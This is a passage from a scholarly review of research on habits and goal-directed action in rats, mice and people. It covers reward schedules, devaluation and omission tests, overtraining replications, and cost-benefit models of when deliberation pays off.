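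In *Striatal Acetylcholine Dip-Rebound Is Induced by Direct-Pathway Neurons*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific signal. They recorded acetylcholine, another chemical messenger, in the dorsomedial striatum of mice that pressed a lever for pellets. Early in training, acetylcholine hardly changed after a pellet was delivered. After 15 sessions in which every press earned a pellet, it dipped about 0.6 seconds after delivery and then rebounded.

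Chen and colleagues then rewarded only half of the presses. The dip was equally large after rewarded and unrewarded presses, whereas dopamine rose mainly after rewarded ones. Finally, presses stopped earning pellets, and free pellets came every 80 seconds on average. By the eighth day the mice pressed less but visited the food tray as often as before, and the dip after a press had disappeared. Throughout this phase, dopamine responded strongly to pellets but little to presses.

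This doesn't yet show that acetylcholine encodes contingency. The procedure removed the earned pellets as well as adding free ones, so the chance of food after a press fell along with ΔP. A signal that tracked only the chance of food after a press would also have disappeared. Hammond's procedure would distinguish these explanations, because it leaves that chance unchanged.

Another result is harder to reconcile with a contingency signal. When each pellet came five seconds after the press that earned it, the dip after the press shrank over six days, and a dip after the pellet grew. The mice pressed as much as before, and every pellet still depended on a press. Chen and colleagues interpret the shift as an updated representation of the contingency, but it looks more like a signal that moves towards whatever most closely precedes food.

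It is also too early to rule out dopamine. *Striatal dopamine release tracks the relationship between actions and their consequences* (Hart, Burton and colleagues, 2024) argues for the claim in its title. In *Lateralized nigrostriatal dopamine pathway activation promotes early reversal learning* (2025), dopamine release in the dorsomedial striatum after a reward was greatest in the first session after the experimenters switched which action earned a reward. A prediction error would also be greatest then, because rewards are most surprising just after the rule changes.

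Jeong and colleagues' test could be repeated with actions. Rats would learn to press a lever for pellets, stop pressing after a period without pellets, and then get free pellets with the lever absent before learning to press again. If animals learn about actions by looking back from rewards, the free pellets should slow relearning. Perez and Dickinson's theory predicts no slowing, because goal-directed strength doesn't change when the memory contains no presses. Under either theory, free pellets given while the rat is still pressing should weaken its knowledge that pressing produces food.

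## Human causal judgments and actions under the two schedules

Researchers have to infer what a rat believes about a lever from how it behaves when they change the food, but they can ask people what they believe. This lets them measure a person's beliefs and actions separately. If an action depends on a belief that it causes the outcome, anything that weakens the belief should also weaken the action.

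Shanks and Dickinson (1991), in *Instrumental judgment and performance under variations in action-outcome contingency and contiguity*, tested people with free outcomes and delays, both of which reduce pressing in rats. People could press a space bar, which sometimes made a triangle on a screen light up. One group rated from 0 to 100 how far pressing caused the flashes. The other group gave no ratings but tried to score points, gaining three for each flash and losing one for each press. Using separate groups prevented people from pressing less just to be consistent with a low rating they had given.

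In the first experiment, pressing in a given second lit the triangle with a probability of 0.875. Without a press, the probability was 0.125, 0.5 or 0.875, depending on the condition. Ratings and pressing both fell as the triangle lit up more often without a press.

In the second experiment, each press had a 75% chance of causing a flash, either immediately or after two or four seconds. In control conditions, the computer replayed the same flashes regardless of what people pressed. Ratings fell as the delay grew, but they stayed above the control ratings at every delay. The points group pressed more than it did in the control condition only when there was no delay.

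Shanks and Dickinson explain this difference by the points lost by pressing. A press gains points on average only if it raises the chance of a flash by more than a third, so someone who thinks the bar has a weak effect has good reason not to press. But people were wrong to think the effect was weak, because delayed presses caused just as many flashes. Shanks and Dickinson argue that two unrelated processes would be unlikely to produce the same error, so the same belief probably underlies both ratings and pressing. The argument is reasonable but not decisive, because a delay should also weaken a stimulus-response link.

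The rate-correlation theory has difficulty explaining the effect of such short delays. With the model's 20-second samples, someone pressing at random moments would experience a correlation of 0.87 without a delay, 0.78 with a two-second delay and 0.69 with a four-second delay. This decline seems too small to explain why people no longer pressed more than in the control condition. To account for the result, the theory would need samples of only a few seconds, at least for people.

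Signalling the free outcomes also has similar effects on belief and action. Shanks and Dickinson cite two experiments, from 1984 and 1985, in which rats responded more when a signal came with each free reward, even though responding did not change how many rewards they got. In 1989 Shanks found that the same treatment made people more inclined to think their action caused the outcome. This is hard to explain if people and rats rely on overall ΔP, but it fits the idea that the surroundings compete with the action for credit. The human ratings also count against the idea that free rewards only reduce the reason to act, because the signal changed what people believed about the action.

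### Judgments on ratio and interval schedules

Reed (2001), in *Human response rates and causality judgments on schedules of reinforcement*, used a game in which each response was an investment that might bring a return. In one experiment, he matched the time between returns on a ratio and an interval schedule, and people responded faster on the ratio schedule. In another, he matched the number of responses per return. People again responded faster on the ratio schedule and also rated their investments as more effective.

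The correlation theory can explain the second result, but the chance of reward per response can't. However, people who respond faster at the same chance of reward also get more rewards per minute, which might have raised their ratings. Perez and colleagues cite this work and Reed's (2001) *Schedules of reinforcement as determinants of human causality judgments and response rates* as evidence that ratings are higher on ratio schedules when experimenters control for either the chance of reward or the reward rate.

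Higher ratings might also come from responding faster. In Reed's third experiment, adding a requirement for short pauses to an interval schedule raised both response rates and ratings. Dack, McHugh and Reed (2009, *Generalisation of causal efficacy judgments after evaluative learning*) also found higher ratings on a schedule that rewarded fast responding than on an interval schedule, even though each response on it was less likely to be rewarded. Perhaps people take their own speed as a sign that responding works.

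People can't be basing their ratings only on how fast they press. With a two-second delay, Shanks and Dickinson's rating group pressed about 21 times a minute when pressing caused flashes and 22 times when it didn't, yet gave higher ratings when it did.

### How much the ratio advantage supports the correlation theory

In Perez and colleagues' choice test, people preferred the ratio dispenser to the regulated-interval one (p = 0.02), which supports the correlation theory against accounts based on reward probability or rewarded pauses. However, the regulated dispenser's chance of reward per coin falls when a person inserts coins faster. Perez and colleagues checked that the two dispensers' chances of reward matched during training but did not report whether they still matched in the choice test. If people sped up in the test, each coin would have become more likely to earn a reward in the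 ratio dispenser than in the regulated one.

People also probably could not have detected the correlation in training. Perez and colleagues simulated someone who has an 83% chance of inserting a coin in each second. At that pace, the ratio dispenser's 8% chance of reward gives a long-run correlation of about 0.12. The simulation covered an hour, but participants had six minutes on each dispenser, or 36 of the simulation's ten-second windows. Over so few windows, chance typically shifts a correlation by about 0.17. People would have noticed the difference only if their pace varied much more than in the simulation. Switching between dispensers in the choice test could have provided this variation.

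Pérez's later study also fits the theory. It found the ratio advantage when comparing the same people across schedules, with the reward rate matched as well. The similar response rates on his two interval schedules are weaker support because they are a null result, and Pérez did not preregister the study.

These experiments are good evidence that people's responding depends on more than the probability of reward. But none of them devalued the outcome, so they can't show that the additional responding was goal-directed.

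### When people act against their beliefs

Causal beliefs and actions don't always change together, as Perez and Soto reported in 2020. In Perez and Urcelay's stockbroker task, too, people's knowledge of the keys predicted neither how fast they pressed in training nor how they responded to the news.

A clearer case comes from people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who often feel driven to repeat actions that they know to be pointless. Vaghi, Cardinal and colleagues (2019), in *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, compared 27 patients with 27 healthy people. Participants could press a space bar to earn 25p rewards, and after each two-minute block they rated its effect from −100 (always prevented reward) to 100 (always caused it). In three of the blocks, a press in a given second brought a reward 60% of the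 time, and only the chance of a free reward differed:

| Chance of reward without a press | Seconds with a press, healthy | Seconds with a press, patients | Rating, healthy | Rating, patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62% | 56% | 56 | 54 |
| 30% | 38% | 53% | 22 | 33 |
| 60% | 29% | 38% | 10 | 8 |

When free rewards came 30% of the time, the patients' average rating was about 20 points lower than without free rewards, but they pressed almost as much. Ratings did not reliably differ between the groups over the whole experiment. Vaghi and colleagues conclude that the patients knew what their actions did but pressed out of habit.

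It seems odd to call the patients' behaviour habitual when it would have earned them more rewards than the healthy participants earned. Pressing cost nothing, and in the 30% block it still doubled the chance of a reward, so someone who wanted the money should have pressed in every second. On these averages, the patients would have earned about 55 rewards in that block and the healthy participants about 50.

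The block with 60% free rewards is a better test, because pressing there made no difference. Both groups cut back, but the patients did so less than the healthy participants (p = 0.03). When asked about pressing when it had no effect, ten of the 22 patients with data said that they had kept pressing, compared with one of the 27 healthy participants. Only two patients explained their behaviour as habit. Others said that they were checking whether anything had changed, or pressing just in case. A person can act on such reasons, even weak ones, without a stimulus-response link. The experiment shows that an accurate belief about an action's effect doesn't fully determine how much a person performs it. It is weaker evidence that habit explains the rest.

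Distraction can also change how people respond to a schedule. In *Human free-operant performance varies with a concurrent task*, Reed (2020) had 40 students press a space bar on RR10, RR30 and RR60 schedules. Students lost one point per press and gained 60 per reward, so the average net gain per press was five points on RR10, one on RR30 and none on RR60. Students who had only this task pressed fastest on RR10 and slowest on RR60, in line with the payoffs. Those who also had to count backwards aloud in sevens pressed fastest on RR30, like animals whose pressing peaks at medium ratios.

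Reed didn't measure beliefs, so the distracted students may have failed to work out the payoffs rather than ignored them. The result still makes people's response speed harder to interpret. In a further experiment, distracted people pressed faster on ratio schedules than on interval schedules with the same reward rate. They could have done this without noticing that faster pressing earned more, because ordinary interval schedules also reward pausing between presses.

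### Starting a bout and continuing it

People and rats tend to press in bouts of several quick presses, separated by pauses. How often they start a new bout depends mainly on how often rewards come in that situation, whichever schedule delivers them. The number of presses in a bout depends more on the schedule and is higher on ratio schedules.

This led Reed to propose that the first press of a bout is a habit triggered by the situation, and that the presses that follow are goal-directed. He tested this in six experiments with 640 students, reported in *Reinforcer devaluation affects within-bout responses to a greater degree than bout-initiation responses*. The students invested in two fictional countries, each with its own currency, while counting backwards in sevens. Reed then told them that one currency had collapsed to a thousandth of a pound, and they continued without seeing any returns.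 He counted a press as starting a bout if it came more than a second after the previous one.

On ratio schedules, students pressed less in the country whose currency had collapsed. On interval schedules, they did so when returns became available every 10, 15 or 30 seconds on average, but not every 60. This resembles Garr and colleagues' finding that rats were more goal-directed on richer interval schedules. Reed also separated presses that started a bout from presses within one. The collapse reduced pressing within bouts on most schedules but had no detectable effect on how often bouts started.

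The second half of this result is less secure. In the first two experiments, students started fewer than ten bouts a minute even before the test, and fewer still once returns stopped, which left little room for a further drop. In Experiment 5, the rate of starting bouts differed between the two countries overall (p < 0.001), but the difference did not reliably change after the collapse. Devaluation may therefore slightly affect how often people start a bout.

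### The feedback function and variable pressing

Two of the experiments also tested the correlation theory. In one, Reed used an interval schedule with an added ratio-like feedback function, as he had earlier with rats. Devaluation reduced pressing within bouts on this schedule, as it did on an RR60 schedule, but not on an ordinary interval schedule with a similar reward rate.

He then trained some students to vary their speed and others to keep it steady before moving both groups to the interval schedule with the added feedback function. As the theory predicts, devaluation reduced pressing within bouts only in the group trained to vary its speed.

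These are among the best results for the correlation theory, because Reed changed the feedback function and the variability of pressing separately. They contrast with Garr and colleagues' experiments, in which the correlation made no difference to rats on interval schedules. But Reed checked the earlier training only by how quickly students earned their returns, not by how much their speed varied afterwards. Also, on the ordinary interval schedule, devaluation had no effect on pressing within bouts in one experiment but a significant effect in the next, although the schedules were nearly the same.

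The results also conflict with part of Pérez and Dickinson's model. In the model, devaluation lowers a single probability of pressing in each second, so it should delay the start of each bout as well as reduce the presses within it. The view that habits are sequences of actions does not fit the results either. If people select a sequence for its outcome and then perform it automatically, devaluation should mainly affect whether they start it.

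### Whether a schedule produces habits

If Reed is right, ratio and interval schedules both produce habitual and goal-directed presses, but in different proportions, so it is misleading to ask whether interval schedules produce habits and ratio schedules don't. Suppose two people each start ten bouts a minute. The one on a ratio schedule adds nine presses to the first press of each bout, and the one on an interval schedule adds one, for totals of 100 and 20 presses a minute. If devaluation halves the added presses and doesn't change the first ones, the totals fall to 55 and 15. The ratio total drops by 45% and the interval total by 25%, although both people have equally strong habits and are equally sensitive to the outcome's value.

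An experimenter with few participants could easily miss the smaller drop and conclude that the interval schedule had produced a habit. But different proportions can't explain everything, because Reed's own experiments sometimes found no effect of devaluation even on presses within bouts. What people learn about their actions also seems to depend on the schedule and on how much they vary their pressing speed.

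Reed's experiments were the first to examine how devaluation affects the two kinds of press, in people or other animals. His account predicts that when their food loses its value, rats on interval schedules will start bouts as often as before but will often press less within them. Researchers who recorded the time of every press in earlier devaluation experiments could test this without training more rats.

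## When insensitivity to a test shows a habit

Researchers usually infer a habit when pressing does not fall after devaluation, but this can happen for many reasons, including weak devaluation.

Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, point out that behaviour can fail to be goal-directed without being habitual. The animal may be confused, may not have learned what the lever produces, or may be trying things out because the food has stopped. Animal experiments are also often too small to detect real effects. If devaluation lowers pressing by an average of half the standard deviation of the change across rats, an experiment that tests ten rats with and without devaluation would detect the effect only about 30% of the time, and the experimenter might report a habit the rest of the time.

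Counting presses over a longer extinction test can make the same animals look more habitual. The gap between pressing for valued and devalued food is often largest at the start of the test, and it shrinks as the animal stops pressing for either.

### Overtraining in people

For years, the only laboratory evidence that practice makes people's actions habitual was a 2009 experiment by Tricomi and colleagues. People in a brain scanner pressed keys for M&Ms and Fritos, which became available every ten seconds on average. An image on the screen showed which snack they could earn. Sixteen people trained for one day and 15 for three. They then ate one snack until they no longer enjoyed it, and pressed the keys again without rewards. The one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group did not.

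de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five failed attempts to produce habits through overtraining. In one, people pressed pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists, and the experimenters then disconnected one wrist. Two others closely followed Tricomi's procedure, with 64 people in New York and 51 in Amsterdam. The three-day groups made about five times as many presses as the one-day groups, yet both groups pressed less for the snack they had just filled up on, with no detectable difference between them.

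De Wit and colleagues' study differed slightly from the original. Tricomi's participants heard only on the first day that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more snacks, so the one-day group heard this on the day of the test and the three-day group heard it two days before. This alone might have made the three-day group look more habitual. De Wit and colleagues repeated the instruction every day. They also suggested that the scanner's noise and stress might have promoted habits in the original study.

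Later work makes the scanner an unlikely explanation. Pool and colleagues repeated the experiment at several sites, and Gera and colleagues repeated it in a scanner. According to Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, neither study found that extra training made people less sensitive to devaluation.

But in Pool's study, about two thirds of participants pressed roughly equally for both snacks, however long they had trained. Pool and colleagues suggested that the task produced habits so readily that one day of training was enough, leaving little room for further training to have an effect. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think that many of these people still wanted the snack. Participants knew that nobody would make them eat what they earned during the test, so they could save it for later. They may also have pressed because they thought the aim was to get a high score.

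### When the outcome keeps its value

To test this explanation, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money in a 2026 experiment. Students pressed keys for pictures of diamonds and gold bars, which added to their pay. The researchers analysed data from 107 students, after excluding 16 who had not learned which image went with which reward. Fifty-five completed two blocks of training in one day, and 52 completed 12 blocks over three days. The students then received a message that one of the rewards would now reduce their pay, and they pressed the keys again without seeing any rewards.

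Both groups pressed much less for the reward that now cost them money, and the amount of training did not detectably change the size of this drop (p = 0.17). A statistical procedure sorted the students into 71 who adjusted strongly and 36 who adjusted less. The strong adjusters made up 56% of the one-day group and 77% of the three-day group (p = 0.04). If overtraining produces habits, their share should have been lower in the three-day group.

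Students who still gave the devalued reward relatively high ratings also adjusted their pressing less (a rank correlation of 0.32). Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the two earlier datasets and found similar but weaker correlations (0.20 and 0.28) between how far satiety had lowered people's liking for the snack and how much they adjusted their pressing. Changes in hunger did not predict how people pressed.

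The procedure for sorting people was also flawed because it used the change in the number of presses. A student who had pressed very little in training could stop completely and still count as insensitive.

This is good evidence that weak devaluation produces some apparent habits, though probably not all of them. Correlations of 0.2 to 0.3 leave most of the differences between people unexplained, although unreliable ratings would weaken any correlation. The new experiment also changed the reward and the method of devaluation, without a comparison group that ate snacks. An explicit warning about losing money might help people override a habit they would have followed after eating a large bowl of M&Ms.

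Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also argue that a valid test of habit must show more habit after more training. This requirement assumes that habits depend mainly on the amount of practice, which is disputed. On the rate-correlation theory, a person whose pressing stays variable could practise for weeks and remain goal-directed.

People can become less sensitive to devaluation with practice outside the laboratory. Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, gave people a phone game in which they could look for gold whenever they liked. Each visit cost one unit of gold, and on about one visit in three they found 15 units, which the experimenters converted into money. On the third day for some people and the tenth for others, the game displayed a message that their warehouse was full, so any more gold they found that day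 would be worthless.

In their statistical model, visits fell by about 88% in people with short training, and by 77% and 72% in two groups with long training. To check whether people had understood the message, the game also gave them five seconds to collect gold at a high price. They collected less when the warehouse was full, and this reduction did not detectably differ between the groups (p = 0.26). Poorer understanding is therefore unlikely to explain the extra visits.

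These results call for some caution because Gera and colleagues had to replace their planned statistical model, which did not fit. An index of each person's sensitivity did not differ between short and long training (p = 0.87). Even after long training, most visits stopped when the gold became worthless, so habit could account for only a small part of what people did.

Practice has had clearer effects under time pressure. In an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues, people learned which key to press for each of four images, then had to press a different key for two of them. Overtrained people pressed the old key more often than less trained people, but only when they had very little time to respond. Pressing the old key is the specific error expected from a stimulus-response link, so it is better evidence of such a link than a mere failure to change. The experiment doesn't show whether people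 would have pressed the key for a reward they no longer wanted.

### Reversing the contingency

An experimenter can make the action counterproductive instead of making the reward unwanted. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) did this in three preregistered experiments in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*. In training, pressing a key in a given second brought coins with probability 0.6, and not pressing brought none. In the test, pressing still brought coins with probability 0.6, but not pressing brought them with probability 0.9. ΔP therefore fell from 0.6 to −0.3.

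Each person learned to press for two shapes over three days, with four times as much practice on one as on the other:

| Experiment | People | Seconds with a press, more practice | Seconds with a press, less practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 90% in training, 38% in test | 88% in training, 36% in test |
| 2 | 57 | 92% in training, 62% in test | 88% in training, 63% in test |
| 3 | 147 | 91% in training, 40% in test | 91% in training, 38% in test |

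People cut back about equally for both shapes. In the first experiment, each person's first test alone gave weak evidence of more persistence after more practice (p = 0.06). The third experiment was large enough to check this and found no such difference (p = 0.38).

The test avoids a problem with Vaghi and colleagues' study of obsessive-compulsive disorder, where pressing still earned more than not pressing in one of the blocks that seemed to reveal habits. In this two-minute test, pressing in every second would earn about 72 rewards, compared with 108 for never pressing.

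But unlike a devaluation test, which requires no new learning, it requires people to discover a new rule during the test. Someone who presses in every second can't discover it, because pressing brings coins exactly as often as before, but someone who presses 90% of the time gets about 11 free rewards in two minutes, where there used to be none.

After the test blocks, people's average rating of the key was negative, but many still thought that pressing helped, and these people pressed more. Molinero and colleagues conclude that they were goal-directed but mistaken. This is plausible, but pressing could also have influenced the belief, since a person who keeps pressing out of habit will not find out that waiting works better.

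### The omission test

The usual version for animals is the omission test that DeRusso and colleagues gave their mice, in which each press restarts a 20-second wait for food. *Lesion of striatal patches disrupts habitual behaviors and increases behavioral variability* calls omission "a robust means of testing habitual responding". *Behavioral inflexibility through overtraining is mediated by reduced mGluR1/5 signaling capacity* describes it as requiring mice only to withhold an old behaviour, not to learn a new one.

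They do have to learn a new relation between action and outcome, though, and fast pressers get little chance to. If a mouse presses at random moments r times a second, its average wait for a pellet is (e^(20r) − 1)/r seconds. This is 34 seconds at three presses a minute, about two minutes at nine, and 39 minutes at 20. A mouse that kept pressing 20 times a minute would have nearly an even chance of getting no pellet in a half-hour test. Pressing in bouts would help, because it leaves longer gaps. Still, if overtrained animals press faster, they may fail the test because they rarely experience the new rule.

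Garr and colleagues raise the more basic objection that an animal could also fail the test because its goal-directed action is well learned. Suppose two rats each use all their past presses to estimate the chance that a press earns a pellet. One has earned 50 pellets from 1,000 presses and the other 500 from 10,000, so both put the chance at 5%. After 500 more presses without a pellet, the first rat's estimate is 3.3% and the second's is still 4.8%. The second rat would keep pressing for longer, even though both act on what they believe and want.

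Manusky and colleagues found that overtrained mice kept pressing under omission, but that result alone did not show a habit. Their devaluation test is better evidence because it didn't require the mice to revise what they had learned about the lever.

An animal can also pass an omission test without being goal-directed. Unrewarded presses weaken a stimulus-response link, and the free pellets may strengthen whatever the rat does instead of pressing. A yoked control partly addresses this problem. In *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory*, pellets came every 30 seconds on average, and each press delayed them by a minute. A partner rat got pellets at the same rate, but its lever did nothing. If the first rat presses less than its partner, the loss of earned pellets and the time spent eating can't be the reason.

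How pressing changes during the session also matters. In *Domain-specific and sex-dependent behavioral alterations in the BTBR mouse model of autism*, BTBR mice responded less under omission than ordinary mice (p = 0.001). But the change in responding over time did not detectably differ between the two strains (p = 0.61), so there is little evidence that either learned the new rule faster.

### Passing devaluation but failing omission

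Suppose a rat presses much less after its pellets become disgusting. In another test, where the pellets are still desirable, it keeps pressing even though each press delays the next pellet. Molinero and colleagues cite studies with a similar pattern, in which damage to hippocampal structures or to certain brain connections left rats sensitive to devaluation but not to contingency degradation.

*Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making* notes that the original definition of goal-directed control requires both kinds of sensitivity, so this rat's pressing doesn't qualify. It isn't a habit either, because it depends on the pellets' value. The paper recommends limiting conclusions to what the experimenter manipulated. Here, the conclusion would be that the rat's pressing depended on the food's value and did not adjust to the new rule.

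This is sensible, but the experimenter could learn more by making the pellets disgusting after the omission sessions and then testing the rat without delivering any. If the rat pressed less, it had probably been pressing for pellets and had failed to learn that pressing now delayed them. If it pressed as much as before, habit would be a better explanation, and the habit may have formed through extra practice between the two original tests. A single lever that the rats can push in two directions, as in Crimmins and colleagues' experiment, would keep them from passing the devaluation test just by avoiding a lever.

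### What a sound test needs

During a devaluation test, the experimenter has to withhold the outcome and also check that each learner, not just the group on average, has stopped wanting it. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats with an aversion to their food kept pressing the lever but visited the food tray less, so the devaluation had evidently worked.

That check doesn't show that the rats knew which food the lever produced. A rat that had never learned this would also visit the tray less and keep pressing. To tell habit from poor learning, the experimenter therefore needs separate evidence that the learner knows what its action produces, such as a later test in which it uses that knowledge.

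The learner should also have no other reason to continue. A goal-directed learner may well carry on if acting brings no penalty, might earn a better score or might reveal whether the rules have changed. A small penalty for each action helps. If the test changes the contingency instead of the outcome's value, the experimenter must show that the learner has had enough experience with the new rule to notice it.

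To interpret a failure to adjust, the experimenter also has to know that the test could have detected an adjustment. Similar learners with a different training history should pass the same test, and the analysis should compare the two groups directly. It should also report how large an undetected effect could be, because a result of "no significant change" can be compatible with a 40% drop.

Even then, the result shows only that the action didn't depend on the outcome's value in that test. To call the action a habit, the experimenter should also show that the situation triggers it. The learner should perform the action when the old situation returns, and less in a situation where it never practised. Turner and Balleine came close to showing this with rats that kept choosing the correct lever for each signal, although they no longer wanted the food.

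## Whether habits are rational when actions barely affect reward

A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants is making a mistake, but the habit behind the mistake could still be a good policy overall. Kool (2018) notes that working out what each action will lead to always takes more time and effort than looking up a stored value. An animal should therefore think ahead only when better choices would earn enough extra reward to justify the extra time and effort. On an interval schedule, pressing faster earns almost nothing extra, so a rat may as well press out of habit, but on a ratio schedule it earns much more, so thinking ahead should be worthwhile.

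If this argument works, it explains why animals should form habits more readily on interval schedules, whereas the rate-correlation theory only describes how they might do so. Several formal theories contain parts of the argument, but combining them is harder than it seems.

### The best speed on each schedule

Suppose a pellet is worth V to a rat and each press costs it c in effort. On an interval schedule, its net gain per minute is the value of the pellets minus the cost of the presses:

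VB/(tB + a) − cB

The gain is greatest at the speed where one more press a minute brings in exactly what it costs. Setting the slope of the first term, Va/(tB + a)², equal to c gives the best speed:

B* = (√(Va/c) − a)/t

If a pellet is worth the effort of 100 presses, and t and a are both 1, the best speed is 9 presses a minute. The rat then earns 0.9 pellets a minute, worth the effort of 90 presses. Subtracting the 9 presses it makes leaves a net gain of 81. Any speed from 6 to 13 presses a minute gives a net gain within 2% of that, so the rat can settle on a roughly suitable speed and never revise it.

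On a ratio schedule that rewards 1 press in 31, each press earns, on average, a reward worth 3.2 times the effort it takes. Every extra press adds to the net gain, so the rat does best by pressing as fast as it can.

This doesn't yet show that thinking is more useful on the ratio schedule, because a fixed speed is nearly as good as a flexible one on either schedule. If the pellet loses half its value, the best speed on the interval schedule falls to about 6 presses a minute, but a rat that stays at 9 loses only about 2% of its possible gain. On the ratio schedule, the reward from each press is still worth 1.6 times the effort, so the rat should keep pressing as fast as it can.

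The schedules come apart if fast presses cost more than slow ones. Niv, Daw and Dayan, in *How fast to work*, assume that the effort of a press rises as the animal takes less time over it, so doubling the speed doubles the cost of each press and quadruples the cost per minute. If 30 presses a minute is the best speed on the ratio schedule, the same costs make about 9 the best speed on the interval schedule. Halving the value of a pellet from 100 units to 50 then has very different effects:

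| | Old best speed | New best speed | Net gain per minute at old speed | Net gain per minute at new speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RI60 | 9.1 | 7.1 | 40.6 | 41.1 |
| Ratio of 1 in 31 | 30 | 15 | 0 | 12.1 |

A rat on an interval schedule loses about 1% by not adjusting, while a rat on a ratio schedule loses everything it could have gained. This is the best case for the argument, but it only covers food that has lost some of its value, not all of it.

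Niv and colleagues' full model also counts the reward that an animal forgoes while it takes its time. On a ratio schedule, the best gap between presses is

τ* = √(K/r̄)

where K is how much effort haste costs and r̄ is the average net reward per unit of time. Hunger makes food more valuable and so raises r̄, which shortens the best gap. It should also make the animal do everything else faster, including pressing for water, so that it can get back to earning food. On an interval schedule, waiting makes the next press more likely to pay, so the best gap is longer.

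The model explains how fast a rat presses, but not whether the pressing is habitual. Perez and Dickinson class the approach as model-free, but Niv and colleagues calculate their values from complete knowledge of the schedule and leave out how an animal would learn them. Niv and colleagues also point out that hunger affects how fast an animal performs a habitual action, but not which action it chooses, so a rat could press out of habit and still press at a sensible speed.

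Real rats may not set their pressing speed by weighing effort against food. A rat that did should press far more slowly on a regulated-probability interval schedule, which has a flat feedback function, than on a ratio schedule, but Pérez and colleagues detected no such difference. If rats don't use the feedback function to set their speed, they are less likely to use it to decide whether thinking is worthwhile.

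### The price of thinking

Some theories treat the disadvantage of thinking as lost time. Dezfouli and Balleine, in *Habits, action sequences and reinforcement learning*, propose that animals join actions into sequences and carry them out without evaluating each step. A sequence forms when the reward lost by not checking each step is smaller than the time saved multiplied by the average reward rate. In one of their simulations, an evaluated response takes 400 milliseconds and a response within a sequence takes 100. At an average of one pellet a minute, the 300 milliseconds saved are worth 0.005 pellets.

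This seems to be the difference the argument requires. For a rat pressing 30 times a minute, one extra press brings in about 0.032 pellets on the 1-in-31 ratio schedule and 0.001 on the RI60 interval schedule. Deciding whether to press is then worth more than 0.005 pellets on the ratio schedule and less than that on the interval schedule.

But the calculation overstates how much the interval rat loses by taking time to think, because the next pellet can still become available while it thinks. If a rat that presses every two seconds adds 300 milliseconds of thought to each press, it slows from 30 presses a minute to 26. It then loses 13% of its food on the ratio schedule but only 0.5% on the interval schedule. A flat feedback function reduces the benefit of choosing well, but it also reduces the loss from choosing slowly by about the same factor. If lost pressing time is the only drawback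 of thinking, the shape of the curve is no reason to think less on an interval schedule.

A defender of the argument therefore needs a disadvantage of goal-directed control that doesn't depend on the schedule, such as mental effort. Dezfouli and Balleine suggest one when they note that performing a learned sequence of actions leaves the animal free to make decisions about something else. They don't apply their theory to the difference between schedules, and they leave why some schedules produce habits to future work.

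*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* has the same time cost but a more precise measure of the benefit. The habit system stores a range of plausible values for each action, and the animal evaluates an action only if

value of exact information > average reward rate × thinking time

Exact information is useful only if it could change the choice. Suppose the uncertainty about an action's value has a standard deviation of one unit of reward. If the action seems exactly as good as the alternative, learning its true value is worth 0.4 units on average. If it seems two units worse, the information is worth less than 0.01 units, because the action is almost certainly worse.

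In the simulation with one lever, pressing is clearly better than going straight to the food tray. As the habit system learns this, the value of further information falls, and thinking stops after roughly 100 trials. Devaluation therefore changes behaviour immediately if it follows 40 trials of training, but not if it follows 240.

This model could predict the wrong schedule effect when applied to pressing speed. On an interval schedule, fast and slow pressing are about equally good, so for a given amount of uncertainty the information is more likely to change the choice. On a ratio schedule, one speed soon looks clearly better and habit can take over. The model gives the usual result only if rats on interval schedules are also much more certain about their options.

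Because deliberation takes time, a rich schedule should also favour habits, since an animal loses more food for each second it spends thinking. Hu and colleagues' first experiment with two levers fits this prediction, but Garr and colleagues found that rats on richer interval schedules were more goal-directed.

### When the food becomes worthless

The larger difficulty is that a devaluation test measures whether a rat stops pressing, not whether it adjusts its speed slightly. When the reward's value, V, falls to zero, the best speed is zero on both schedules. The interval feedback function is flat around 30 presses a minute, but the reward rate still falls to zero if the rat stops pressing.

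A rat on RI60 and a rat on the matching ratio schedule can both press 30 times a minute and earn 0.97 pellets a minute. If the pellets become worthless, both rats waste 30 presses a minute by carrying on, and if the pellets become disgusting, both also receive them at the same rate. So neither rat has more reason than the other to notice the change.

Rats usually press faster on ratio schedules than on interval schedules, so they would waste more effort if they kept pressing after the reward lost its value. That could give them a better reason to keep considering whether to press, but it can't explain Wiltgen and colleagues' experiment, in which ratio and interval mice pressed at similar speeds and only the ratio mice reliably adjusted to the loss of value.

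The defender could reply that food rarely becomes worthless. That could make habits rational, but it can't explain the difference between the two schedules. Suppose thinking takes as much effort as one press a minute, and a habit would waste 30 presses a minute whenever the food was worthless. Thinking then saves effort only if the food is worthless in more than one session in 30, and this threshold is the same on both schedules.

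The argument also depends on the premise that an animal can't check what its food is worth only on the rare occasions when the food becomes worthless. It must check routinely or not at all. Hunger rises and falls every day, and if fast pressing takes a lot of effort, a rat on a ratio schedule gains a lot by adjusting to these smaller changes in the food's value. It is therefore already checking when the food becomes worthless. A rat on an interval schedule gains almost nothing from everyday adjustments, and complete devaluation is too rare to make checking worthwhile by itself.

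This version is coherent, but it assumes a lot. Fast presses must take more effort than slow ones, thinking must have a drawback besides lost time, and everyday changes in value must determine whether the animal thinks at all. An experimenter could test the last assumption by making complete devaluation common. Before some training sessions, rats on an interval schedule would eat their fill of the food they earn. If habits are a rational response to stable values, these rats should remain goal-directed for longer than rats that are always trained hungry. The sated sessions should be short and unrewarded. Because unrewarded presses also weaken a habit, a control group should have the same number of unrewarded sessions while hungry.

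The slope of the feedback function also leaves out the effort that thinking can save. *Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network* points out that the slope is essentially the same on fixed and random intervals. Yet DeRusso and colleagues' mice formed habits only on random ones. A cost-benefit account can explain this better than the slope alone. A rat that keeps track of time could collect each pellet on a fixed schedule with one well-timed press, whereas timing saves much less effort on a random schedule.

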